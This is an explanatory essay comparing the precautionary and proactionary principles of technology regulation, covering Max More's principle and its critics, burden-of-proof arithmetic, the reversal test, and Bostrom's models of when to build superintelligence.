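1. **Freedom to innovate.** The company may go ahead unless the government makes a case for stopping it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company wins.
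2. **Objectivity.** Officials forecast the effects by a structured method that they publish. They pick experts with no stake in the result and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the answer they favour. Public alarm doesn't count as evidence.
3. **Comprehensiveness.** They list the reasonable options, including no action, and estimate what people would lose without the bacterium and what farmers would use instead. Here that means more fertiliser, more run-off and more algal blooms.
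4. **Openness.** Farmers, their neighbours and people who fish downstream all get a hearing.
5. **Simplicity.** The method should be no more complex than necessary. This sits awkwardly with the two long steps on objectivity and comprehensiveness, and in 2008 More added that one should simplify only as far as the other principles allow.
6. **Symmetrical treatment.** Damage counts equally whether nature or technology causes it. If a wild grass could invade the same meadow without any help from engineers, officials should worry about it just as much.
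7. **Triage and priorities.** Known threats come before hypothetical ones, so officials deal with the run-off before the stray gene. Human health comes before the environment ("within reasonable limits"), immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent damage before damage that passes.
8. **Proportionality.** Officials may consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". They then discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it, and keep the restriction in proportion. A bare strip around each field might pass where a ban would not.
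9. **Respect for tradeoffs.** People differ in what they value, and should make their own choices where that is feasible. A hungry region might accept a risk that a rich one refuses, although the gene may not stop at the border between them.
10. **Renewal.** Officials set a date or a trigger for looking at the decision again.

Much of this would suit a cautious regulator, and several of the steps were already in the European Commission's procedure. In a July 2005 lecture on nanotechnology, published as *Proactionary Nano-Policy* (2006), More said that his principle was not inherently biased against either innovation or caution. That is true of steps 2 to 6, but not of step 1, under which the innovator wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive. It is true of step 8 only if "significant" has a sensible meaning, and More never gives it one.

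The lecture also explains why More wanted so much procedure. He lists eighteen biases that distort human judgement, from overconfidence to groupthink, and says our brains handle very rare events badly. He thinks regulators are also biased, because one who approves a harmful drug may end up on the front page, while one who blocks a useful drug hears nothing about it. As an example, he blames the US Food and Drug Administration for approving thalidomide, which caused terrible birth defects. In fact, the agency refused to let the manufacturer sell the drug, and the official responsible, Frances Kelsey, received a presidential award. More's general point about incentives may still be right, because patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know which drug would have saved them.

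### Six objections to the precautionary principle

More published the proactionary principle together with an attack on the precautionary principle. He holds that all versions of the precautionary principle are inadequate, including the ones he calls weak, which cover only serious or irreversible harm. He raises six objections, but not all of them apply to the weak versions.

His first complaint is that users of the principle imagine the new technology at its worst and assume that refusing it will have no disastrous results. This is a good objection to the extreme version, under which any conceivable harm blocks an invention. Rio's Principle 15 only stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and the government can still judge how likely the damage is.

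More also thinks precaution distracts people from dangers they already face, such as infection and famine, because money spent on a hypothetical threat can't be spent on a real one. This objection does apply to the weak versions of the precautionary principle, because a measure can be a cost-effective way of dealing with one threat and still be a worse use of public money than mosquito nets. The objection is weaker when the company pays for the extra trials, since the health ministry then has as much money for nets as before.

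More's complaint that precautionary regulators treat regulation as harmless is close to Sunstein's, but More adds that richer countries tend to be healthier, so a principle that holds back economic growth will damage health. The complaint is decisive against the extreme formulation. It has some force against Wingspread, which doesn't require anyone to weigh the lost benefits but does require a panel to consider taking no action. It has little force against the Commission's version, which requires officials to compare costs and benefits, or against Rio's, which requires measures to be cost-effective. The link between wealth and health is also a weak argument in any single case, since banning one pesticide may have no measurable effect on a country's income.

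More then accuses users of the precautionary principle of favouring nature over humanity. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that nearly all the dangerous chemicals people are exposed to are natural, while people fear the synthetic ones. In his lecture, however, More concedes that the principle doesn't explicitly favour nature, and that the bias lies in how people use it. Someone could therefore accept his objection and still apply the Rio version to natural and artificial threats alike.

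He objects most strongly that the precautionary principle unfairly shifts the burden of proof, casting innovators as reckless before anyone has examined the evidence. This clearly applies to Wingspread and to the extreme formulation, but Rio assigns no burden of proof, and the Commission allowed the shift only case by case. Whether the shift is unfair depends on which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

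Finally, More contrasts precaution with the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction without a court, a burden of proof or any liability for the harm the injunction does. The comparison fits a ban under any version of the principle, even a weak one, if officials impose it on thin evidence. But common-law courts sometimes order people to stop before any harm has happened, so the difference is one of degree.

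So only the point about distraction and, for some measures, the one about injunctions count against Rio. More's main historical example doesn't support his case either, because it predates both Rio and Wingspread. Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, went off the market in 1989 after what he calls "misinformed public clamor". His distinction between weak and strong versions is also a problem. In the lecture he attacks a version he found in the journal *Nature*, which is limited to "serious or irreversible harm" but requires precautions even when the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. That version is weak by his own test, yet it is far more demanding than Rio.

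### A small, disputed chance of killing everyone

More's examples are mostly chemicals, crops and medicines, where the worst outcome is bad but limited. His principle is harder to apply to the kind of danger Bostrom called existential.

Suppose a laboratory has designed a self-copying nanomachine that destroys malaria parasites and would save 500,000 lives a year. Some competent experts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would mutate, spread out of control and kill everyone. Others put the chance at 1 in 10 million. Only releasing the machine would settle the matter.

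Several of More's clauses favour releasing the machine. Malaria takes precedence because it is a known and proven threat, while the danger of a runaway machine is hypothetical. Malaria is also immediate and certain. Because the experts disagree, the people who want to stop the machine have not clearly met their burden of proof.

Other clauses support restraint. Extinction is the most irreversible impact possible, and discounting for adaptation does not reduce its weight, because nobody could adapt to it. Version 1.2 also ranks risks to human life above risks to other species, but this supports restraint less than one might expect, since malaria kills people too. The clause does not distinguish a threat to half a million people from a threat to everyone, and More dropped it in 2008.

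Officials may consider a restriction only if the harm has "both significant probability and severity", so the ranking of the two threats matters only when this condition is met. The condition can be read as two separate tests, in which case a 1 in 1,000 chance might fail the first however severe the outcome. It can also be read as a single test, in which a worse outcome makes a smaller chance significant. Most people judge risks in the second way. They would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of rain but would not board an aircraft with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. More's summary, which favours measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", supports the second reading, while the word "both" supports the first.

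More also says to prefer the option with the highest expected value. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, as many as the machine would prevent in sixteen years. On that estimate, release is worthwhile only if nobody would otherwise find a good remedy for malaria within sixteen years. On the other estimate, the expected loss is 800 lives, and the machine would save that many in less than a day. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born will want a far smaller chance than 1 in 1,000. More's priorities don't mention future generations, and the one that puts immediate threats before distant ones tends to weigh against counting them.

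The drafting is also flawed. More tells officials to find the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats", but expected value already gives less likely harms a smaller weight. Someone who calculates it and then also gives priority to more certain threats will discount the extinction risk twice.

The Markkula Center's *The Principles of Prevention, Precaution, Prudent Vigilance, Polluter Pays, Gambler's, and Proaction*, a comparison of risk rules by an ethics institute in California, concludes that the proactionary principle "does not cope well" with existential risks. One alternative it describes is the "Gambler's Principle" of the philosophers Hans Jonas and Michael Davis. In Davis's version, if no benefit would make us accept a certain harm, we should rule out any design that risks it, "however small the probability". This would clearly rule out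 the malaria machine, even if its chance of causing extinction were only 1 in 10 million. But it would also rule out almost any powerful technology that somebody could plausibly connect to extinction, and it doesn't help us decide if refusing the machine also carries a tiny chance of extinction.

The legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, defend a narrower precautionary principle. They agree with critics that the ordinary one is too simple. But they think it is rational for regulators to act against a harm that would be worse than needlessly losing the benefit, if the regulators know only that the chance of harm is somewhere between 0 and 1. Extinction is worse than another century of malaria, so this too leads to refusal, provided the uncertainty is that extreme. If regulators trust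 experts enough to put the chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, they know more than the principle assumes and have to weigh the probabilities instead.

More could fix his principle by stating that a smaller probability counts as significant when the harm is greater. The principle would then support halting some technologies, and people would argue about the estimates of probability and harm. As written, it allows one reader to conclude that nobody may consider restricting the machine and another to conclude that nobody should release it. This gap also matters for AI, which More has argued against halting in recent years.

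### Do the two principles differ in practice?

The American philosophers J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle think this sort of flexibility is normal. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), they argue that both principles address the same situation, in which a new technology may do good or harm and scientists can't yet say how much. Under precaution, people study the technology before they act, while under proaction they act and study the results. But More doesn't recommend acting in total ignorance, and no serious defender of precaution wants to stop all industry. So the disagreement is about how much knowledge to gather first, which is a difference of degree. Holbrook and Briggle say More makes the principles look like opposites only by describing precaution in its most extreme form.

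They point to the clause on "significant probability and severity", which they think leaves "plenty of interpretive room" for restrictions. They also note that many defenders of precaution already accept More's demand to count the risks of regulating. The bacterium case partly supports their view, since a government that followed Rio and one that followed More could both end up with bare strips around the fields and a review after a few seasons.

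Holbrook and Briggle also give a more cynical account, in which people choose a policy first and a principle afterwards. Their main example is fracking, which forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas. An environmentalist and an investor can both claim to be cautious because each wants to avoid the worst outcome, whether that is polluted water or a poor return. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about solar and wind power. Similarly, a libertarian who likes innovation may become precautionary when drilling starts near his house.

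They therefore don't want officials to treat either principle as a formula for making decisions. They would replace the phrase "burden of proof" with "burden of risk", which divides into practical questions: who should pay for the studies, who will bear which possible harms, and who will limit the damage. In both the paper and its revised version, *Knowledge kills action*, they also argue that someone who merely applies a predetermined principle isn't really acting.

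Steve Fuller, a social theorist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, who works on law, disagreed with Holbrook and Briggle by email in March 2013. Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013) published the messages as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*. Lipinska objected that Holbrook and Briggle's reading turns the precautionary principle into a mere tool for inquiry. Everyone agrees that officials should assess risks, she wrote, but the principle matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. Holbrook replied that he and Briggle intended to undermine the principle in this way.

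Fuller thinks the two sides disagree about what human beings are for. The precautionary side sees humanity as part of nature and finds meaning in that. The proactionary side sees nature as material for human purposes and wants to leave our biological origins as far behind as possible. In Fuller's phrase, the question is whether we are "animals suffering from too big brains" or "deities in need of more resources". He accepts that people compromise in particular cases, but says they start from one presumption or the other. With fracking, for example, they presume either that it is bad until the drillers show that the damage will be small, or that it is good until opponents show that damage is probable.

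Briggle had already told Lipinska that someone can have a proactionary outlook on life without any formula for turning it into policy. He is probably right, since plenty of people who love nature also want new vaccines. But Fuller's point about presumptions doesn't depend on his philosophy of human nature. If the evidence on the bacterium never gets better than 2 pots in 40, Wingspread's rule favours continued precautions and More's favours the company. The principles lead to similar decisions only when officials have enough evidence to weigh. Fracking shows how much a difference of degree can matter. Holbrook and Briggle contrast Texas and Pennsylvania, where companies drilled and fixed problems along the way, with New York, which paused for studies. New York's government later announced a ban, at the end of 2014.

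Fuller and Lipinska set out their position at length in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Their proactionary principle differs somewhat from More's. More wants to protect innovators from restriction, whereas Fuller gives government a large role, through a welfare state that rewards people for taking risks and looks after them when the risks go wrong. In a short essay for a *Guardian* blog, Fuller writes that welfare states have concentrated on protecting people at the expense of promoting them. He also argues for distrusting forecasts of catastrophe, because a scientific model that predicts the end of the world in fifty years will have been replaced within twenty-five. That is a good reason to expect the forecast to change, but a better model might predict a worse catastrophe that comes sooner.

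### Prudent vigilance

American officials had to choose between these approaches in 2010. That May, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, announced that it had made a bacterial cell that was controlled by a synthetic genome and could copy itself. President Barack Obama gave the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues six months to report on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new abilities. The commission's report was *New Directions* (2010).

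The commission's chair, the political theorist Amy Gutmann, explained its reasoning the following year in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (Gutmann 2011). She wrote that the commission rejected an "extreme action-oriented approach", which pursues progress without limits, as "irresponsibly brazen". It also rejected an "extreme precautionary approach", which blocks progress until all possible risks are known and neutralised, as "overly wary". It chose a middle course, "prudent vigilance", which means assessing benefits and risks before a project starts, after it starts and as the technology spreads, while keeping some means of limiting its use. The commission unanimously decided against a moratorium and against new regulations for the time being, but recommended a risk assessment before anyone released synthetic organisms into the open.

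This compromise is less even than it looks. The report doesn't mention the proactionary principle when it describes its two extremes, and Beyleveld and Brownsword added the word "proactionary" when they quoted it. Neither extreme matches a principle that anyone in the debate had seriously defended, since More's principle allows restrictions and the Rio Declaration allows progress. Gutmann's commission also endorsed "regulatory parsimony", which means only as much oversight as is truly necessary. Work therefore continues by default, and those who want more oversight have to show that it is needed, which is close to More's first component. The assessment before release is closer to precaution.

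Prudent vigilance suits a field where mistakes start small and people can correct them, and the commission had concluded that synthetic biology posed only limited risks at that stage. Assessing the malaria machine after its release would be too late, so the decision to release it would depend entirely on the assessment beforehand and on the same disputed estimates.

Fifty-eight environmental, religious and public-interest groups objected as soon as the report appeared. According to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*, they said the commission had ignored the precautionary principle and put too much faith in "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an engineered organism if it escapes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* adds that they objected to the commission's reliance on industry to regulate itself. Newspapers disagreed about which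 side the commission had taken. The *Washington Post* reported in its headline that the commission urged caution, while the *New York Times* reported that it had given synthetic biology a green light.

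## Who must prove what: burden of proof, the status quo and the cost of delay

A regulator can follow most of the European Commission's procedure and most of More's at the same time. But Wingspread and More are incompatible on the burden of proof, because Wingspread puts it on the proponent of an activity and More puts it on whoever proposes a restriction.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can ban something safe or allow something harmful. In research, statisticians call a false alarm, such as linking a harmless chemical to cancer, a type I error, and a missed danger a type II error. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, researchers usually guard harder against false alarms. They assume there is no link until they have strong evidence of one, because a false claim in the scientific record can mislead people for a long time. A regulator who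 does the same in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who alleges harm. Officials disregarded the danger of asbestos because it was unproven, and by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

With the same evidence, reducing the risk of restricting a safe technology increases the risk of allowing a harmful one, and vice versa. Vecchione (2017), in *Science for the Environment*, warns that rules designed to avoid one of these errors can expose the public to danger in this way. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but the burden of proof only affects which is more likely.

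The choice matters more when the rule demands more proof. If a company has to show only that its product is more likely safe than not, the burden of proof decides little more than the cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. If it has to show safety beyond reasonable doubt, the burden decides most hard cases. The economist Kim Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), equates "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability above 99 per cent but below 100. In 2002 the American environmentalist Brent Blackwelder put forward a version of the precautionary principle that demands still more. It would stop an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Blackwelder's version is closer to More's extreme formulation than anything the Wingspread conveners wrote, although it covers only significant damage.

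The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that has to demonstrate safety has a reason to run trials, but one that may sell its product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason to avoid them, since a trial costs money and could lose the company its permission to sell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which opponents first have to produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company then has to supply information about the product. For chemicals and crops, where trials are possible, this is better than putting the whole burden on either side. It helps less when nobody knows what a trial would look like, as with general AI in 2000.

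### One set of numbers, two answers

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit worth 10 units but may also cause damage worth 1,000. Experts put the probability of damage between 0.1 and 5 per cent, so the expected damage (the probability multiplied by 1,000) lies between 1 and 50.

| Probability of damage | Expected damage | Benefit minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest estimate) | 1 | +9 |
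| 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 5% (highest estimate) | 50 | −40 |

The break-even probability is 1 per cent, which falls inside the range the experts dispute. Two regulators can therefore both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the company has to prove safety to a high standard, it has to rule out the 5 per cent estimate. It can't, so the regulator forbids the technology. If the opponents have to prove danger to a high standard, they can establish only the 0.1 per cent that every expert accepts, so the regulator allows it.

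Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the matter either. The ordinary average is 2.55 per cent, which is a reason to forbid. The geometric mean, which people sometimes prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.7 per cent, which is a reason to allow.

Some writers would drop the burden of proof and use expected value alone. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues that strongly lopsided burdens lead to extreme conclusions, and that expected value already justifies a lot of caution about novel and transformative technologies. In the illustration, for example, if the damage were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01 per cent, below even the lowest estimate, and the experts' disagreement would no longer affect the decision. But when the break-even probability lies inside the disputed range, someone still has to choose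 an estimate, and that choice decides the outcome, as the burden of proof did before.

A regulator can also pay for a study before deciding. Suppose officials think the two extreme estimates are equally likely to be right. If they have to decide today, they will forbid the technology and gain nothing. If they could learn from a study which estimate is correct, then half the time they would allow the technology and gain 9 units. The study is therefore worth 4.5 units on average, and waiting for it makes sense as long as its cost and the losses from delay add up to less than that.

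Kaivanto builds a similar idea into a traffic-light model of AI regulation. The signal depends on the expected cost of a mistaken ban divided by the expected cost of a mistaken approval. In the illustration, this ratio is about 10 at the lowest estimate, 1 at the break-even point and about 0.2 at the highest. The regulator should stop the technology (red) when the ratio is very low, let it through (green) when the ratio is very high, and wait and monitor (amber) in between. The width of the amber range depends on how well science can tell dangerous products from safe ones. If people don't trust the science at all, the amber range disappears and each interest group goes by its own estimate of the costs. Kaivanto thinks this is enough to polarise a society even if everyone accepts the same rule.

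Kaivanto concludes that weak forms of the precautionary principle and of its rival in European policy, the "innovation principle", are compatible, because both require officials to weigh both kinds of error. The strong forms are incompatible, because their defenders refuse to trade safety or innovation for anything else. On this view, More's principle is a mixture. It requires officials to weigh losses on both sides, but it also sets which side prevails when the result is inconclusive.

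### Is precaution just a preference for things as they are?

More says people put the burden of proof on innovators because the precautionary principle biases institutions "toward the status quo". A favourable post on Econlib (2007), an economics website, makes the complaint in economic terms, arguing that progress people never see because somebody blocked a change is as much a loss as the losses they do see. Any rule that makes newcomers prove themselves does favour what already exists, so the question is whether what exists deserves that advantage.

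*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper applies the test to a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. One of its examples of the bias is a survey of electricity customers in California, who chose between six combinations of price and reliability. In a group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

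Applied to the intelligence treatment, the test has these steps:

1. A critic says that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. Most critics will say no. They then have to believe that the present level is a "local optimum", a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Of all the levels that intelligence could have, few can be local optima, so it would be a surprise if the present one happened to be among them.
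5. The critic therefore owes an explanation. If none is available, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord used the test on *Beyond Therapy*, the report that had provoked More's summit. In it, the president's council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but said it would not want to shorten lives either. The council therefore needed to explain why it thought the current lifespan was about right, but it did not.

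The reversal test moves the burden of proof, much as More does, but Bostrom and Ord justify the move with an argument about probability instead of the value of freedom, so critics can answer it. A critic might argue that evolution has already found the best value for a trait, which is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. A critic might also argue that changing would cost too much. Making everyone four inches taller would mean new clothes, vehicles and doorways for no obvious gain, and Bostrom and Ord accept that leaving height alone may be right. Or a critic might hold that we have no duty to replace ourselves with different people, however good their lives would be.

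The most important answer for precaution is risk. Even if we may not be at the best point, staying put can be prudent when the possible gains from moving are small and the possible losses are very large. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because the results may also be better than expected. It favours the status quo only when the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They add that cleverer people might protect themselves better against plagues and other threats. This is a good reply about a treatment they have assumed to be medically safe, but it doesn't help with the technology in the illustration, where the dispute is about whether the expected losses are greater.

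Bostrom and Ord also devised a "double reversal test" to deal with these answers. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Nearly everyone would take the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless someone intervenes. Nobody would poison the water to prevent that, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if the water had never been contaminated.

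They think the verdict already takes account of risk, but it does so only because people have lived with the therapy for years by the time the chemical disappears. Suppose farmers released the soil bacterium to make up for a natural loss of nitrogen, and ten years later the nitrogen came back. If the bacterium had done no harm, hardly anyone would try to wipe it out. An official deciding on the first release doesn't have those ten years of evidence.

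Both tests also need a quantity that can go up or down, but releasing a new organism is a yes-or-no decision with no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the tests are less definitive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. This caveat applies to general AI, which would be an extremely large change.

The speed of AI research is a quantity, however, so the test can be applied to it. Someone who wants a halt passes, because they can say that going faster would be bad and going slower would be good. Someone who dislikes both changes has to explain why the current speed is right. The charge of status quo bias is therefore weakest against the people who want the most drastic restriction. In 2026 many people signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of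 the Frontier*, most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and are trying to prevent an enormous acceleration. They could answer the test by arguing that change itself is disruptive, since institutions need time to adjust.

### What delay costs

More's other argument for his burden of proof is that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity, X-rays or travel beyond walking distance. The list shows that a rule against all risk would have been terrible, but it includes only technologies that turned out well.

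Delaying regulation can also do harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws on the experience of pandemics to argue that, in some systems, the harm from postponing regulation multiplies while the losses from acting early only add up. An outbreak of 10 cases that doubles every three days reaches 320 cases after fifteen days, whereas closing a market fifteen days early loses fifteen days' trade. Where a danger grows like this, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports early restriction.

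Bostrom estimated the minimum loss from delaying space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a year before More wrote his principle. Stars are burning energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. If each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives more than 10 trillion potential lives lost for each second that settlement is delayed. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

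Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians who count all possible lives should care far more about safety than speed, even though the argument seems to favour haste. His reason is that the galaxies will last for billions of years. If the usable time is one billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of it, while an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years. His conclusion agrees with the rule of thumb "maxipok" (maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome) from his paper the year before.

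The conclusion depends on counting future lives at full value. If one discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, a year's delay reduces the value of everything after it by about 1 per cent, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth roughly a year's delay. Bostrom says the waste can still be enormous with some discounting. The trade-off between risk and delay is much more sensitive to the discount rate.

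A utilitarian of this kind may want everything More wants, including long lives, intelligent machines and cities in space, and still disagree with him about the burden of proof. On the billion-year figure, a ten-year halt wastes one part in a hundred million of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than that. Nobody could prove an effect that small. Under More's principle, the people who want the halt would therefore lose the argument, though by Bostrom's reasoning they might easily be right. But if the halt raised existential risk by one in a hundred million, perhaps by leaving people without some protective technology, it would be a mistake even if the delay itself wasted nothing. So the loss from delay is negligible, and the case for a halt depends on whether it makes extinction more or less likely.

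Max More is much closer to a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, which Bostrom considers in the same essay, extinction is bad because it kills everybody now alive, and the lives that never begin don't count. If nobody living today will see the great future, each of us would lose about forty years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty and disease. If a cure for ageing might let some of us live to see that future, people who die waiting for it lose something enormous. Such a utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and will put more emphasis on speed.

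### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom repeated the point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide, summarizes this perspective as one that "favors speed". He later made it the subject of a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which he answers writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette and others who want a ban. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

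His simplest model has two options, building superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today live about 40 more years on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and the average rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises average life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of failure up to about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that ageing is cured. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

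Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. About one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, but a year of safety research removes some fraction of the remaining risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year's fall of 5 points far outweighs the deaths, so waiting is right. Under Bostrom's formula, the launch should come after about nine years, when the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait to about eleven years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait shortens to about seven.

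In more elaborate versions of the model, safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If other medical advances were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent, he thinks the best launch date might be fifty years from now.

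The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides about his own operation, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. People's interests also differ, and Bostrom himself says that the old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. The model's average hides some of this. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years, although few people who would consider the first would agree to the second.

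In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy, but a critic in an online discussion of it expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a better view. In his foreword to the online version, he says he had planned to include an analysis based on existential risk, which "might never get done".

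In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the world waits to launch AGI until another year's delay would improve the chance of a safe launch by no more than the chance of extinction from other causes in that year. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than that, so giving them better safety techniques could lead them to launch sooner.

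Bostrom's emphasis has changed a great deal since 2003, but the arguments of *Astronomical Waste* still stand, and the difference between its two kinds of utilitarian can now be measured in years. If the same machine carries a risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about those now alive should wait about nine years. If other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years, by which time the machine's risk is just under 1 per cent. If there were no other dangers, someone with Bostrom's billion-year horizon should wait about 170 years.

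## Learning by trial and error, and harms that cannot be undone

The models of when to launch a superintelligence assume that researchers can make it safer during a delay. The best argument on More's side is that people learn what is safe mostly by trying things and repairing their mistakes, and learn little by waiting. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made this argument decades before More wrote his principle.

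### Wildavsky, More and Kelly

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky had recently argued in an article that "no risk is the highest risk of all", and four days after the accident he defended this view in a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979). He wrote that scientists learn by rejecting hypotheses, and voters by removing bad governments. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have seen the early ones fail. If inventors had needed a guarantee against error, they would never have developed the steam engine.

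Wildavsky turned this into a theory in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). It contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers after they appear and learn to bounce back. Banning a drug is anticipation, while having an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is resilience. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky argues that anticipation is the better strategy only if the authorities know what will go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge.

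He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks. If twenty towns try different ways of cleaning their water, a few will choose badly, and the others can copy whatever works. If a ministry imposes one method on all twenty, a mistake affects every town, and there is no other method to compare it with.

History gives this argument some support. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report in the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* that the American death rate fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. Over the same century, people adopted cars, pesticides and nuclear power. But the sociologist James Short objects in his review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) that governments contributed to the improvement by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. A society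 can therefore take many risks and still become safer, but the figures don't show that it would have done as well without regulators.

More drew on the same idea when he wrote that being proactive includes "learning by acting". He preferred to compensate people for harm and repair the damage rather than prohibit a technology. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, then reduced More's ten components to five in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on his blog The Technium.

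Kelly favors testing technologies through use mainly because early tests reveal only their direct effects. People who tested the first cars worried that the engine would explode or the brakes would fail. The larger harms, such as exhaust from millions of cars and long commutes, appeared only when nearly everyone was driving. Kelly therefore wants people to try new technologies immediately and keep testing them for as long as anyone uses them. He would compensate victims quickly for actual harm and find better uses for technologies that do damage. People could stop spraying DDT on crops, for example, and use it in homes to fight malaria.

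### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it, trace it to its cause and can still correct it. Cars meet these conditions, since engineers added seat belts and cleaner exhausts after the damage became clear. CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, met them more narrowly. Industry had used them for over forty years before chemists realised the danger in 1974, and governments agreed to phase them down in 1987. If the damage had been faster, they might have acted too late. Kelly's observation that a technology's worst effects show up only when it is almost everywhere also weakens his argument, because that is when the technology is hardest to withdraw.

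Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He thought people's habits for dealing with danger came from epidemics, wars and accidents, which had happened many times and left survivors. Those habits might be useless against a disaster that can happen only once. Bostrom wanted a "proactive" approach, in which people foresee new dangers and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them. Two years later, Max More used a similar word, "proactionary", for a principle that puts much greater trust in experiment.

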